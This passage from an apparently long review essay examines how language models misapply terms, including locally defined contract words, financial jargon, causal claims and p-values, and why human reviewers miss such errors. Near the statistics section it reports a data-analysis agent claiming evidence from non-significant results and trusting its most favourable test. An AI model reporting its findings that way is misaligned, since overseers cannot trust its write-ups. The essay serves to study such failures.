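The cap maker's report contained the correct definition of the index. In other cases, the model has not seen the part of the document that contains the relevant definition. Contracts, technical manuals and online communities often define familiar words in their own way. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested how models answer questions with and without these definitions.

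One of their examples is a distribution agreement in which "Trademarks" means only the names listed in Exhibit A. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. If a competitor uses a confusingly similar name not on the list, the distributor has no duty under that clause to report it. Nothing in the reporting clause suggests that the word has a narrow meaning, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra got this wrong when it saw that clause alone. It got it right when it also saw the definition.

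Models often lack the relevant definition, because many systems search a long document and give the model only a few passages. When Wu and Xiao ran such searches on contracts, the passages included the definition only 29 to 44% of the time.

To a reviewer, this mistake would look just like a fluent category error, but the cause is different because the model lacked the definition. To separate the two causes, Wu and Xiao first tested whether models follow a new definition when they have it. On 1,244 short items written by people, GPT-6-astra did so 99.8% of the time, GPT-5.6-terra 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 63.0%. The two GPT models had little trouble with these items, though applying a definition is harder in some other tasks, as the invented physical worlds showed.

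The main experiment used vocabulary that Wu and Xiao invented for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Some terms were common words with new meanings, some were made-up words, and others were common words in their usual sense. Models answered four-option multiple-choice questions about passages containing these terms. Without the definitions, two models made the following errors.

| Type of word | Questions | GPT-6-astra wrong | DeepSeek V4 Flash wrong |
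|---|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 156 | 36.5% | 44.2% |
| Made-up word | 158 | 12.7% | 25.3% |
| Common word in its usual sense | 142 | 4.2% | 14.8% |

GPT-6-astra's 4.2% is imprecise because it comes from only six errors, but the gap between it and 36.5% is too large to be due to chance. Made-up words caused far fewer errors than redefined ones, when they should have caused at least as many if the problem were just that models had never seen a term used this way. The reason is probably that a made-up word forces the model to rely on the context, whereas a familiar word comes with a meaning that seems to fit.

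#### Asking the model again

A reviewer who doubts an answer might ask the model the same question several times. Wu and Xiao tried this with DeepSeek V4 Flash on 761 questions. The model's most likely answer was wrong for 229 of them. They then drew ten more answers to each question with some randomness. For 93 of the 229 errors, or 41%, all ten repeated the same mistake.

Asking again sometimes helped. In 61 of the 229 cases, all ten new answers were correct. But a majority vote among the ten was still wrong in 142 cases, or 62%. It was wrong in 65% of cases with redefined words and 43% of cases with words in their usual sense, though the second figure comes from only 21 cases.

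The model's stated confidence was even less useful. Suppose a reviewer takes one wrong answer and one right answer at random and guesses that the less confident one is wrong. For DeepSeek V4 Flash's answers on familiar words that had been redefined, that guess would be correct about 46% of the time, no better than a coin toss. Using disagreement among the ten answers instead did slightly better, at 56%. On made-up words, stated confidence was a better guide, at 72%.

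Wu and Xiao did not run the repeated-answer test on GPT-6-astra, so its errors may be less persistent. They did test the confidence scores that another model, Jev, reports with its answers. On the invented vocabulary, the score picked out the wrong answer in about 64% of such pairs without definitions, and in 82% with definitions that a model had drafted from the source. A model's confidence may therefore be more informative when it has the definition, although it also makes far fewer mistakes then.

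Consulting a second model may not help much either. DeepSeek V4 Flash also missed 78% of the questions that GPT-6-astra got wrong, compared with an expected 29% if their errors were unrelated. Some of this overlap may come from questions that were hard for both models, rather than from redefined words. Either way, agreement between the models gives a reviewer only weak evidence that an answer is right.

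#### Supplying the definition

On the invented vocabulary, giving DeepSeek V4 Flash the original definitions raised its accuracy from 70% to 97%. The definitions corrected 209 errors and introduced six. Wu and Xiao also asked the model to explain each term from its own knowledge before answering. This raised its accuracy only to 71%, because the explanations introduced almost as many errors as they corrected. A model that defines a term before using it may therefore only be restating its own misunderstanding.

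Some of the improvement could have come from matching words, since a definition may share vocabulary with the correct option. Wu and Xiao therefore looked separately at 180 questions in which a simple count of shared words did not single out any option. The original definitions still raised accuracy on these from 62% to 91%, while the model's own explanations lowered it to 54%.

Real contracts were harder. GPT-5.6-terra got 320 of 1,500 questions about them wrong. Adding the contract's definition corrected 163 of these errors but also made 83 right answers wrong, so accuracy rose only from 79% to 84%.

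Contract definitions often depend on other parts of the document. One question could not be answered from the definition alone because the answer was in an exhibit redacted from the published contract. Other remaining errors may come from faulty questions or from the model misapplying the definition, and the data do not show how many come from each.

How the questions were written also seems to matter. On a separate set of 671 contract questions that focused more directly on definitions, accuracy rose from 77% to 98% with the contract's own wording, but only to 90% with a model-drafted paraphrase. A reviewer should therefore give the model the original text of a definition, along with any clause or exhibit it refers to.

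#### Limits of the study

Models drafted nearly all of the questions and the answer keys, and people checked few of them. Wu and Xiao had two models compare 20 answers from each source with the original documents. Both models found support for 18 of the answers about the invented vocabulary and 13 of those about contracts. In two further sources, which Wu and Xiao treat as exploratory, both models found support for only three of the answers about Reddit communities' jargon and five of those about a cryptocurrency exchange's manual.

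One author then reviewed 27 questions, most of which the two models had disagreed about, and judged 14 to be invalid or without enough support in the source. These included six of the nine contract questions reviewed. Because the review focused on doubtful cases, it cannot show how common faulty questions are. Removing the 14 barely changed the results, but most of the other questions have not been checked.

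Faulty answer keys are a smaller concern for the invented vocabulary. DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed with 97% of those keys after reading the definitions, which would be very unlikely if many of them were wrong. The contract results deserve more caution, since a faulty key can make a correct answer count as an error both before and after the model sees the definition.

The error rates also don't measure how often people meet this problem, because Wu and Xiao designed the questions to fall at the boundaries of definitions and included more of the difficult contract questions. After adjusting for the extra difficult questions, they estimate that GPT-5.6-terra would get 13% of their full set of 6,529 contract questions wrong without definitions. Adding definitions improved scores by about one percentage point at most on two existing tests, one about extracting clauses from contracts and one about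 what contracts imply. The models also had to choose an answer, whereas in practice a model might search the document for a definition or ask the user what a term means.

### Professional terms in finance, law and software

Professions redefine ordinary words, as contracts do, and *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the new meaning can be entirely different. Even outside a profession, a word can have a sense that a model omits. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes a judge who asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan". ChatGPT described only the sled, although in parts of the United States the word also means a knitted cap. The answer was correct but incomplete, and it could have misled a court in a case about a hat.

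Publicised failures of AI-assisted reports tend to involve fabrications. *FinReasoning* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) mentions two reports, prepared by the consulting firm Deloitte for Australian and Canadian authorities, that contained made-up references. Misused terms are harder to expose, so public cases probably give a poor idea of how common such misuse is.

Zhu and colleagues also looked for errors in text that models had written. They gave 200 long financial texts to five models, including GPT-5, and had the models continue the texts or write questions and answers about them. Expert reviewers found that the models repeatedly misused terminology, as well as getting facts wrong and contradicting themselves. This is direct evidence that models misuse financial terms even when no one plants the errors. However, the researchers were compiling a list of error types for a benchmark, and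 the list doesn't show how often each type occurs.

Exam results suggest that models may struggle more with concepts in finance than in engineering. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025) tested models on questions from the Chartered Financial Analyst exams, which many investment professionals take. For every model and exam level, the most common type of error was a lack of knowledge, which included misunderstanding a concept and using the wrong formula. But in the engineering problems of Gull and colleagues, calculation slips were more common for three of the four models. The finance study attributes its result to the exams' specialised accounting rules, valuation conventions and ethical codes. However, it tested older models, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, and its lack-of-knowledge category also includes not knowing a rule, which is not a fluent category error.

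Training a model on financial material does not necessarily solve the problem. *FinChain* (2025), which treats misapplying financial concepts as a separate type of error, compared GPT-5-mini with Finance-Qwen, a model adapted for finance. Finance-Qwen made errors on most of the 200 questions, and the errors were of many types.

#### Finding misused terms in financial documents

He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, planted 4,123 errors in 973 financial documents, most of them in Chinese. One of their 15 error types is misused terminology. In one example, a company "obtained substantial equity funding through debt financing", although equity funding comes from selling a stake in the company and debt financing is borrowing. In another, "price-to-book ratio" replaces the correct term, "price-to-earnings ratio".

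The researchers grouped the types into three categories. General errors, such as a date of 31 April, require no financial training to find. Errors of financial knowledge include misused terms, wrong units and references to the wrong law. Errors of financial reasoning include contradictions and wrong totals. Two second-year finance students reviewed 100 of the documents, and the table shows detection rates for the students and two of the models. An error counted as found only if the reviewer also identified its type.

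| Reviewer | General errors | Financial knowledge | Financial reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance students | 61% | 45% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 52% | 57% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 33% | 23% |

All three found general errors more often than errors of financial knowledge. GPT-4o detected 67% of misused terms and 91% of impossible dates, while Qwen3-14B detected 18% and 71%. These results, some of which come from people, support the premise that reviewers find conceptual errors less often than other errors. The scientists in the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues showed nearly the opposite pattern, but they were reading about their own papers, while the students were still learning the subject.

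The students' result is weak evidence about professional reviewers, because only two students took part and the published figures do not separate misused terms from other financial-knowledge errors. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage, because the researchers used it to create the errors. It also raised many false alarms, and only 43% of the financial-knowledge errors it reported were real and correctly classified, compared with 85% for the students. Both models are now old, but GPT-5 found only half of the 198 errors of all types in a smaller set of English documents.

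Planted terms may also be easier to find than the mistake about the cap maker. A careful reader can see from the sentence alone that equity funding does not come from debt financing. The claim that a market with an index of 5,200 is highly concentrated contains no such contradiction, so the reader has to go back to the shares to find the mistake.

#### Judging definitions from memory

*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* suggests that a reviewer who tried to avoid the problem by having a model check every definition in a report would get many false alarms. The researchers tested the models on both the altered definitions and the 4,618 correct ones, which came from an international standard that gives words such as "fault", "failure" and "error" separate meanings.

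All the models except Claude Opus 4.6 rejected about 90% or more of the altered definitions, but they also rejected 62 to 84% of the correct ones, often for faults that did not exist. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 75% of the correct definitions but also 37% of the altered ones.

GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning had the highest detection rate (96%) and the highest false-alarm rate (84%). If half the definitions in a report were wrong, only about 53% of those it flagged would be wrong, barely better than picking definitions at random. The models detected replaced words more often than missing qualifications. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 83% of the definitions with replaced words but only 48% of those with a phrase removed, and a single phrase can be all that distinguishes a local definition from the word's ordinary meaning.

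## Causation and statistical significance

A report can use the word "cause" in its usual sense and still misapply it. For example, a model may correctly state that a correlation does not establish an effect, then present a correlation as an effect a page later. Models can also misuse "statistically significant", and reviewers may miss the error because many of them misread the term too.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

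The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal claim, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) models a scoring scale on them. An association is a pattern in the data, such as faster growth among firms that use a certain sales tool. An intervention claim is about what would happen if someone changed something, such as by giving the tool to firms that lack it. A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened in a particular case, such as how fast one firm would have grown last year without the tool.

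Evidence for an association may be no evidence at all about an intervention. Suppose large firms grow 14% a year and small firms 4%, whether or not they use the tool. Of 100 users, 80 are large. Of 100 non-users, 20 are large. The average growth of each group is:

- Users: (0.8 × 14%) + (0.2 × 4%) = 12%
- Non-users: (0.2 × 14%) + (0.8 × 4%) = 6%

Firms that use the tool grow twice as fast as firms that don't, although the tool has no effect on growth. Firm size is a confounder, meaning that it affects both the supposed cause (having the tool) and the outcome (growth).

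The difference disappears when an analyst compares firms of the same size, since large firms grow 14% and small firms grow 4%, with or without the tool. To predict the result of an intervention, the analyst applies those rates to all 200 firms, half of which are large. Average growth would be (0.5 × 14%) + (0.5 × 4%) = 9% if every firm had the tool, and also 9% if no firm had it. In Pearl's notation, E(growth | tool) is the expected growth among firms that have the tool, which is 12%, and E(growth | do(tool)) is the expected growth if every firm were made to have it, which is 9%.

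| Level | Question | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do users grow faster than non-users? | Yes, 12% against 6% |
| Intervention | Would firms grow faster if someone gave them the tool? | No, 9% either way |
| Counterfactual | Would this user have grown more slowly without it? | No |

The calculation works because size is the only confounder in the example. In a real market, ambitious managers might both buy more tools and expand faster, and a breakdown by firm size would not reveal that.

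Counterfactual claims need even more evidence. If the tool added three points to the growth of half the firms and took three points from the other half, its average effect would be zero, but half the firms would be right to say they would have grown more slowly without it. Even a well-run randomized trial would mainly measure the average effect, so it might not show whether the tool helped a particular firm.

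Suppose a tool's users grew 12% on average and non-users 6%, and a model writes that the tool raised growth by six points. Both averages and the subtraction are correct. But when a checker replaces "raised" with its definition, the sentence becomes "users grew six points faster than they would have without the tool, because users grew 12% and non-users 6%". The second clause does not support the first, and different figures would not fix that.

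### Causal claims without the word "cause"

"Driven by" often appears in accounting breakdowns. Suppose a company's sales rise by $10 million, with $8 million of the increase in the north and $2 million in the south. An accountant may write that the north drove the growth, meaning only that most of the increase appears there. But the company may have moved customers who account for $3 million in sales from its southern office to its northern one. Without the move, sales in each region would have risen by $5 million. A model that uses this accurate breakdown to recommend hiring more salespeople in the north has treated a share of a total as a cause.

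"Contributing factor" is a causal claim, even though it sounds more modest than "cause", because it implies that the outcome would have been smaller or less likely without the factor. In the growth example, using the tool predicted growth but did not contribute to it. Learning that a firm uses the tool raises the best estimate of its growth from 9% to 12%, which helps an investor choose between firms but doesn't help a manager decide whether to buy the tool. A report that calls the tool "a key predictor of growth" and then recommends it has moved from a predictive claim to a causal one without new evidence.

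Causal wording is common in published research. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) used a trained classifier to sort 81,132 conclusions from observational studies, in which researchers observe people without assigning them a treatment. It found causal claims in 31.0% of the conclusions, counting verbs such as "increase", "lead to" and "contribute to". Some of those claims may be justified, since a careful observational study can support a causal conclusion. The paper also cites earlier findings that general readers struggle to tell a causal claim hedged with a word such as "may" from a claim of correlation. Adding "may" is therefore a poor way to tell readers how strong the evidence is.

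### Earlier tests of causal reasoning

*Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (2024) tested whether three models would turn correlations into causes when asked to write news headlines from study abstracts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so the least. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) describes an example in which lifestyle and health awareness were confounders and a drink's brand label had no effect on health, but models could still conclude that it did.

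A model can also report an effect even when the data contain no association. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, adapted a task that psychologists use to study the same illusion in people. They wrote 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients, each recording who took a treatment and who recovered. In every list, recovery was equally common with and without the treatment. For example, if 40 of 100 treated patients and 40 of 100 untreated patients recover, the recovery rate is 40% in both groups, so there is no evidence that the treatment works.

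The models rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 ("non-effective") to 100 ("totally effective"). The average rating was 76 for GPT-4o mini, 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini answered 0 most often, about a fifth of the time, and GPT-4o mini never did. Ratings were no lower for invented drugs and diseases, so they probably weren't based only on training data about real medicines.

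These figures may exaggerate the problem. As Carro and colleagues acknowledge, models may avoid the ends of a rating scale, and here the only correct answer was at one end. The models also had to count as many as 100 patients, so some of the errors may come from miscounting. All three models date from 2024, and the researchers did not give the same lists to people.

The best-known older benchmark is CLadder, released in 2023, which generates yes-or-no questions at all three of Pearl's levels. Each question describes which variables affect which others and gives the relevant probabilities. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on a new set of 9,866 questions. GPT-4 answered 71.0% correctly. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 93.5% correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 94.7%.

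Clarke and colleagues doubt that such scores show causal reasoning. A simple statistical program that used only surface features, such as the length of the question and the first two numbers in it, scored 87%. On one type of question, the correct answer depends only on whether the wording includes "not". When the researchers deleted the description of what affects what, the accuracy of five leading models fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted numbers needed to calculate the answer, accuracy was still 11 to 21 points above chance. They think the models probably learned patterns in how the questions were generated from copies of CLadder in their training data.

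That explanation may be incomplete. GPT-5.5 scored only 81.4% without extended reasoning, so working through the questions evidently helped. The researchers also report that every commercial model they tried scored at about chance (50%) on CounterBench, a similar set of questions. But it is odd for models as different in ability as GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to get the same result, and the test itself, or the prompt asking for one-word answers, may be partly responsible.

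### Causal caution in business advice

Even a sound score on CLadder would not show whether a model can judge if evidence supports a causal conclusion, because the benchmark supplies the causal structure. This is the judgement an analyst most needs. Okumura uses "causal caution" to mean a model's tendency to withhold a causal conclusion that the evidence does not support, and tested four 2026 models for it.

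Okumura designed the test's six scenarios about companies adopting generative AI so that none would justify a causal conclusion. In one, consultants took 40% less time to write reports after their firm introduced AI, but the firm may have improved its working methods at the same time. In another, companies that invested more in AI also cut more jobs, but their size or industry could explain the pattern.

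Each scenario had two versions. The academic version was a request to examine the data from a causal perspective and say whether they showed an effect. The practical version was a request for management advice. Each model answered each version ten times, making 480 answers. Claude Opus 4.7 scored every answer from 0 to 3, and answers that scored at least 2 counted as cautious. To score at least 2, an answer had to name a specific problem, such as a confounder or reverse causation, where the supposed effect is really the cause.

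In a second experiment, Okumura collected another 60 practical answers from each model and replied to each answer with one sentence, "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." The last column of the table covers only first answers that lacked caution.

| Model | Cautious in academic version | Cautious in practical version | Became cautious after the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
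| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 91.8% (45 of 49) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.0% (49 of 50) |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% (52 of 52) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 71.4% (40 of 56) |

Okumura concludes that the models have the ability but suppress it when a user wants practical help, perhaps because their training rewards helpfulness. The results do rule out plain ignorance. The follow-up line does not mention confounders, so a model that named one in response must already have been able to produce the objection.

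However, the academic and practical versions differ in more than tone. Five of the six practical prompts leave out the data. One says only that a company would like to adopt AI agents to improve efficiency and asks, "Where should we start?" A model that answers with a list of first steps has not misread a correlation, because the prompt doesn't contain one. Only the prompt about report writing repeats its figure, the 40% reduction, and 34 of the 40 answers to it were cautious. Of the 200 answers to the other five prompts, one was cautious.

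Okumura deliberately left the figures out of one version to avoid changing the information along with the context, though omitting them changed the information anyway. The paper attributes the exception to the prompt's wording, since that prompt asked how to judge whether to adopt AI, while the others asked how to carry out or promote a plan. But the prompt also differed from the others in including data, so the experiment itself has a confounder, and either difference could explain the result.

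The practical figures of 6.7 to 18.3% therefore measure how often a model volunteered a causal objection, usually when the prompt gave it no evidence to object to, rather than how often models avoid misreading data. Such objections can still matter. One prompt asked how to explain to a board that AI would make decisions more efficient, and a careful adviser would have asked how anyone knew that it would. Omitting this question isn't a fluent category error, but it would be one to tell the board, based on a correlation, that AI "has been shown" to make decisions more efficient.

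The follow-up prompt may also restore less than it appears to. It mentions causal relationships, and the scale rewards answers that discuss them, so the prompt comes close to giving the model the answer. Okumura did not test a neutral request to think again. No scenario included good causal evidence, such as a randomised trial, so the experiment could not measure a false-alarm rate. A model that attached the same warning about confounders to every study would have scored perfectly.

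The scoring is a smaller concern. Claude Opus 4.7 scored the answers and was also one of the four models tested, but Okumura scored 50 answers without seeing the model's scores, and the two agreed on 90% of them. All 50 were practical answers from Claude Opus 4.7, so the check did not cover the academic version or the other three models. The 480 answers came from 12 prompts, all in Japanese and all about generative AI in organisations, so the range of cases is narrower than the number of answers suggests.

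Asking a model to reconsider takes almost no effort, so a reviewer could reasonably do it for any recommendation that depends on a causal claim. The reply is most useful as a list of things to check. In the growth example, the reply might well be that firm size explains the difference, but someone would still have to compare firms of the same size to find out.

### Misread statistical significance

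A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were really no difference, not the probability that the result is due to chance. As *Statistical methods for linguistic research* (2016) explains, the calculation starts by assuming no effect, so even a very low p-value cannot make an effect certain.

A low p-value also doesn't show what caused a difference. If the 200 firms in the growth example are a sample from a larger market, the six-point gap between users and non-users is more than ten times its standard error, the typical size of chance variation in such a gap. The p-value is then far below 0.05, even though the tool has no effect. McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, note that researchers nevertheless treat significance as evidence of causation and practical importance.

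Their own study concerns a different mistake, treating a significant result as proof of an effect and a non-significant one as proof of no effect. They asked twelve models from the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude families three questions, 100 times for each combination of wording and p-value. Earlier studies had asked researchers the same questions.

One question described terminal cancer patients who wrote daily about either their own blessings or other people's misfortunes. The first group lived an average of 8.2 months after diagnosis and the second 7.5 months. The models had to choose the most accurate summary, which was that the first group lived longer on average, because 8.2 is more than 7.5 whatever the p-value. Most ChatGPT versions were nearly always right when the answer options began with a reminder that they concerned only the people in the study. Without the reminder, some models,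 including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered differently depending on whether p was just below or just above 0.05.

This is a clear example of a fluent category error. Statistical significance concerns what we can infer from a sample about a wider population, but the models applied it to a comparison of two averages within the sample.

Another question asked the models which of two drugs would give a new patient the better chance of recovery. Of the patients who took Drug A, 52% recovered, compared with 44% for Drug B. According to Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* (2025), an article from McShane's business school, the models almost always chose Drug A when p was 0.049 and very rarely when it was 0.051.

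McShane and colleagues count Drug A as correct in both cases. If nothing was known about the drugs beforehand, the probability that A is better is one minus half the p-value, which is 97.55% for a p-value of 0.049 and 97.45% for 0.051. Someone might reasonably prefer the more cautious answer, "cannot be determined", but they should then give it at both p-values, because the probabilities differ by only a tenth of a percentage point.

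The third question asked which drug to recommend to doctors. Several Gemini and Claude versions changed their answers at the threshold, while GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mini did well. Kellogg Insight slightly oversimplifies the results by reporting the same pattern for all three questions.

The researchers also added the American Statistical Association's principles on p-values to the prompt. One of these principles warns against basing conclusions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. Adding them did not help and may have made the problem worse. A later reasoning model, o3-mini, also changed its answers at the 0.05 threshold on both drug questions.

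In a report, the same mistake can make studies that agree appear to conflict. In McShane's example, a first study has a p-value of 0.005 and a repeat has 0.19. A model might write that the second study failed to confirm the first. The two estimates lie about 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero. If they point the same way and are equally precise, they differ by 1.5 standard errors. That difference has a standard error of √2, or about 1.4, so its p-value is about 0.29. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that large.

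#### Newer models and data-analysis agents

Results on newer models are less specific. *Beyond Accuracy* (McGee, Smith and Cabrera, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6, on 73 multiple-choice questions from statistics exams. Scores ranged from 55 to 78%. A vocabulary analysis found that the models' explanations all discussed much the same concepts, and the researchers concluded that the models differ less in which concepts they invoke than in how reliably they apply them. That fits the idea of a fluent category error, but the scores understate the models' knowledge because some questions depended on results from an earlier question that the models could not see, and a model that declined to answer got no credit. GPT-5 was plainly wrong on only about 10% of the questions, and failed to reach or give an answer on another 23%.

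A clearer example comes from an agent that analyses data and writes up the results. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) shuffled every column of a dataset separately, which destroyed any real relationship, and then asked GPT-5.2-Codex whether having children makes extramarital affairs less common. The agent found affairs among 25.7% of people without children and 24.7% of those with children, and its two tests gave p-values of 0.78 and 0.87. It then wrote that the data provided evidence of an association between having children and fewer affairs, and rated its "yes" at 80 out of 100.

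The agent chose relevant tests and reported their results. Someone who reran them would get the same p-values and would find the error only by asking what those values mean. A p-value of 0.87 is almost no evidence of a difference.

Such reports were exceptions. Across 11 shuffled datasets, with 100 runs on each, the agent's average rating ranged from 7 to 32 out of 100, which counts as a "no". Rewolinski and colleagues attribute the vast majority of the false "yes" answers to the agent misreading significance or trying several tests and trusting the most favourable one, but they do not say how often each occurred. Having a second agent review the work helped little. It estimated how often a repeat of the analysis would give a more positive answer, but on shuffled data its estimates bore little relation to the actual results of the repeats.

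### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

Researchers have much the same trouble with the 0.05 threshold as the models do. *Abandon Statistical Significance* (McShane et al., 2017) cites evidence of it in medicine, psychology, economics and other fields. The paper also describes a 2002 study in which Haller and Krauss showed people at psychology departments a simple test result with a p-value of 0.01 and six statements about what it meant. All six were false, and the instructions warned that this was possible. None of the 44 students rejected all six. Only four of the 39 lecturers and professors who did not teach statistics did, and only six of the 30 who taught it.

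People who build language models have similar difficulties. *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (2019) reports a survey in which language-technology researchers answered two questions about p-values, and the most popular answer to each was wrong.

A reviewer who shares a model's misconception cannot catch the resulting error by judgement alone. Suppose a model cites a p-value of 0.051 as evidence that two groups of cancer patients lived equally long. A reviewer who believes that a non-significant result means no difference will check the p-value, see that it is above 0.05 and approve the claim. Reading more slowly would not help, because the claim matches the reviewer's belief.

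Adding reviewers helps less than it seems. Suppose everyone in half of a company's teams shares a misreading, and reviewers in the other teams each independently catch it 60% of the time. A single reviewer finds 30% of these errors on average. A second reviewer from the same team raises that to 42%, but adding more reviewers from that team can't raise it above 50%.

A misconception can also help a reviewer catch an error. Someone who divides all results at 0.05 would immediately spot the agent's mistake about affairs, since 0.87 is far above that threshold. But the same reviewer will miss errors that follow the 0.05 rule and will raise false alarms. If a model correctly writes that the first group of patients in the study lived longer on average, with a p-value of 0.051, the reviewer may "correct" it.

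It is unclear how many reviewers hold these beliefs, or how firmly. *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?* (2020) cites studies in which only a small fraction of participants treated p-values as all-or-nothing, or in which the tendency was mild, though it also cites one in which statisticians showed the tendency too. Haller and Krauss counted anyone who accepted at least one of six false statements, so their figures do not show how common any single misreading is.

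McShane suggests that models make these mistakes because they learn from text by people who make them, which is plausible but untested. However, models do not pick up every human misconception. In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025), junior psychology students believed 63% of the myths tested and senior students 51%. The rates were 24% for GPT-4o and 8% for a Llama 4 model. Models' training text may include more corrections of popular myths than of the standard misreadings of a p-value.

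Reviewers can catch some of the errors a misconception hides while still believing it. A reviewer who thought 0.051 proved there was "no difference" would still find the false sentence about the cancer patients if written instructions required comparing the two averages before accepting that phrase.

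## Why a misused term reads as correct

A reviewer who misunderstands p-values will approve a model's misuse of them. The argument's second premise is that fluent category errors give few warning signs even to readers who know what the term means. Psychologists have studied a similar effect since 1981, but mostly with trivia questions, so applying their results to AI analysis requires some care.

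### The Moses illusion

Most people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, often even though they know that it was Noah in the Bible. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, and it is the best-known semantic illusion.

Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated in *From Words to Meaning* (1981) that people can overlook a wrong term even when they know the right one. According to Speckmann and Unkelbach's *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (2020), Erickson and Mattson warned participants that some questions might be unanswerable, then included four with a wrong term. Participants who knew the relevant fact still answered as if the term were correct 52.3% of the time.

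In a second study, participants judged whether statements were true or false, and the wrong name came first, as in "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark". The error rate fell to 26.5%. A reviewer also judges statements, so the lower figure may be the better guide to reviewing. But Erickson and Mattson changed the task and the position of the name together, so the drop could come from either change.

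Later experiments confirmed that the illusion depends partly on where a sentence directs attention. Analysts often put a term in a part of the sentence that readers aren't focusing on. A reader might question "The jar market is highly concentrated" but accept "Because the jar market is highly concentrated, the company can raise its prices", since the second sentence leads the reader to judge the claim about prices.

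Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether people would catch wrong terms more often if the right answer was always among the options. Participants answered 40 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a wrong term. Every question included the option that it could not be answered, and the instructions said that such questions might appear. In an online experiment with 200 Americans, participants missed the error in 53% of the faulty questions. The researchers then checked whether each person had the relevant knowledge, for instance by asking which biblical figure took the animals onto the ark. Excluding the questions for which a participant lacked that knowledge lowered the rate only from 54% to 52%.

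In two further experiments with 613 students in Germany, some students gained 15 or 30 cents for each correct answer and lost the same amount for each wrong one, while "don't know" cost nothing. At the higher rate, a student could earn up to €12. The table gives the combined results for the faulty questions.

| Gain or loss per question | Gave the usual answer | Noticed the fault | Answered "don't know" |
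|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 44% | 9% |
| 15 cents | 41% | 45% | 11% |
| 30 cents | 39% | 46% | 12% |

Money made the students slightly less likely to be fooled, but mostly because they skipped more questions. The number of correct answers did not change significantly. The students detected roughly 45% of the flawed questions, but they also rejected about 11% of the sound ones.

These participants knew that errors were possible, and half the questions contained one. Reviewers of a good model's work would see far fewer errors. Bottoms and colleagues (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, found that people caught errors more often when errors were more common, so a reviewer who rarely sees misapplied concepts might miss a larger share of them.

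### Competing explanations

The evidence counts against the idea that people notice the wrong name but politely answer the question they think the experimenter meant. Reder and Kusbit tested this in 1991 by telling some participants to take each question literally and others to ignore small mistakes. If people normally spot the mistake and overlook it, ignoring mistakes should be harder because it adds a step, but participants found it easier. Speckmann and Unkelbach's results also count against politeness, since their participants could be both cooperative and correct by choosing the option for unanswerable questions. If laziness were the main cause, the money should have helped more.

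The explanation that best fits these results is partial matching, in which a reader compares a sentence with memory only until enough of it matches. *The Moses illusion* describes a first pass that flags a possible mismatch and a second that inspects it closely. Moses, like Noah, is an Old Testament figure to whom God gave commands involving water, so the first pass doesn't flag him and the second never happens.

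Researchers who study language comprehension have a related idea, "good-enough" reading. *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys, 2025) describes it as a quick, rough interpretation that runs alongside a slower, detailed one and often finishes first. In this explanation, the reader goes wrong when working out what the sentence says, rather than when comparing it with memory as in partial matching, though the two explanations could both be true.

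Good-enough reading also explains mistakes that have nothing to do with remembered facts. "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine until someone tries to say what it means, because it starts by comparing numbers of people and ends by comparing numbers of trips. *Bilinguals are better than monolinguals in detecting manipulative discourse* (Leivada, Mitrofanova and Westergaard, 2021) tested Greek versions of such sentences on 276 people. Those who spoke only Greek rejected them 39% of the time, compared with 56% for those who also spoke a Germanic language, who took longer to answer. Both groups judged more than 80% of the ordinary sentences correctly.

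The jar sentence has a similar structure. Each half makes sense on its own, but "because" is the wrong way to join them. The comparison isn't exact, because the jar sentence has a clear meaning and is simply false.

Under either explanation, readers could still get some warning. Beucler and colleagues had people answer trivia questions, some containing a wrong word, under time pressure while doing a second task, and then let them reconsider without a time limit. Some people spotted the wrong word immediately. Those who missed it were less confident than people answering the correct versions, even in their rushed first answers. So the premise is too strong if it means that readers who miss an error sense nothing wrong. This lower confidence may still be of little use to someone reviewing a long report, who will also feel unsure about many true sentences.

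Beucler and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people fell for the illusion more often when they had to keep something else in mind. A reviewer who is also tracking figures, sources and a deadline is in a similar position.

### Why a related word passes

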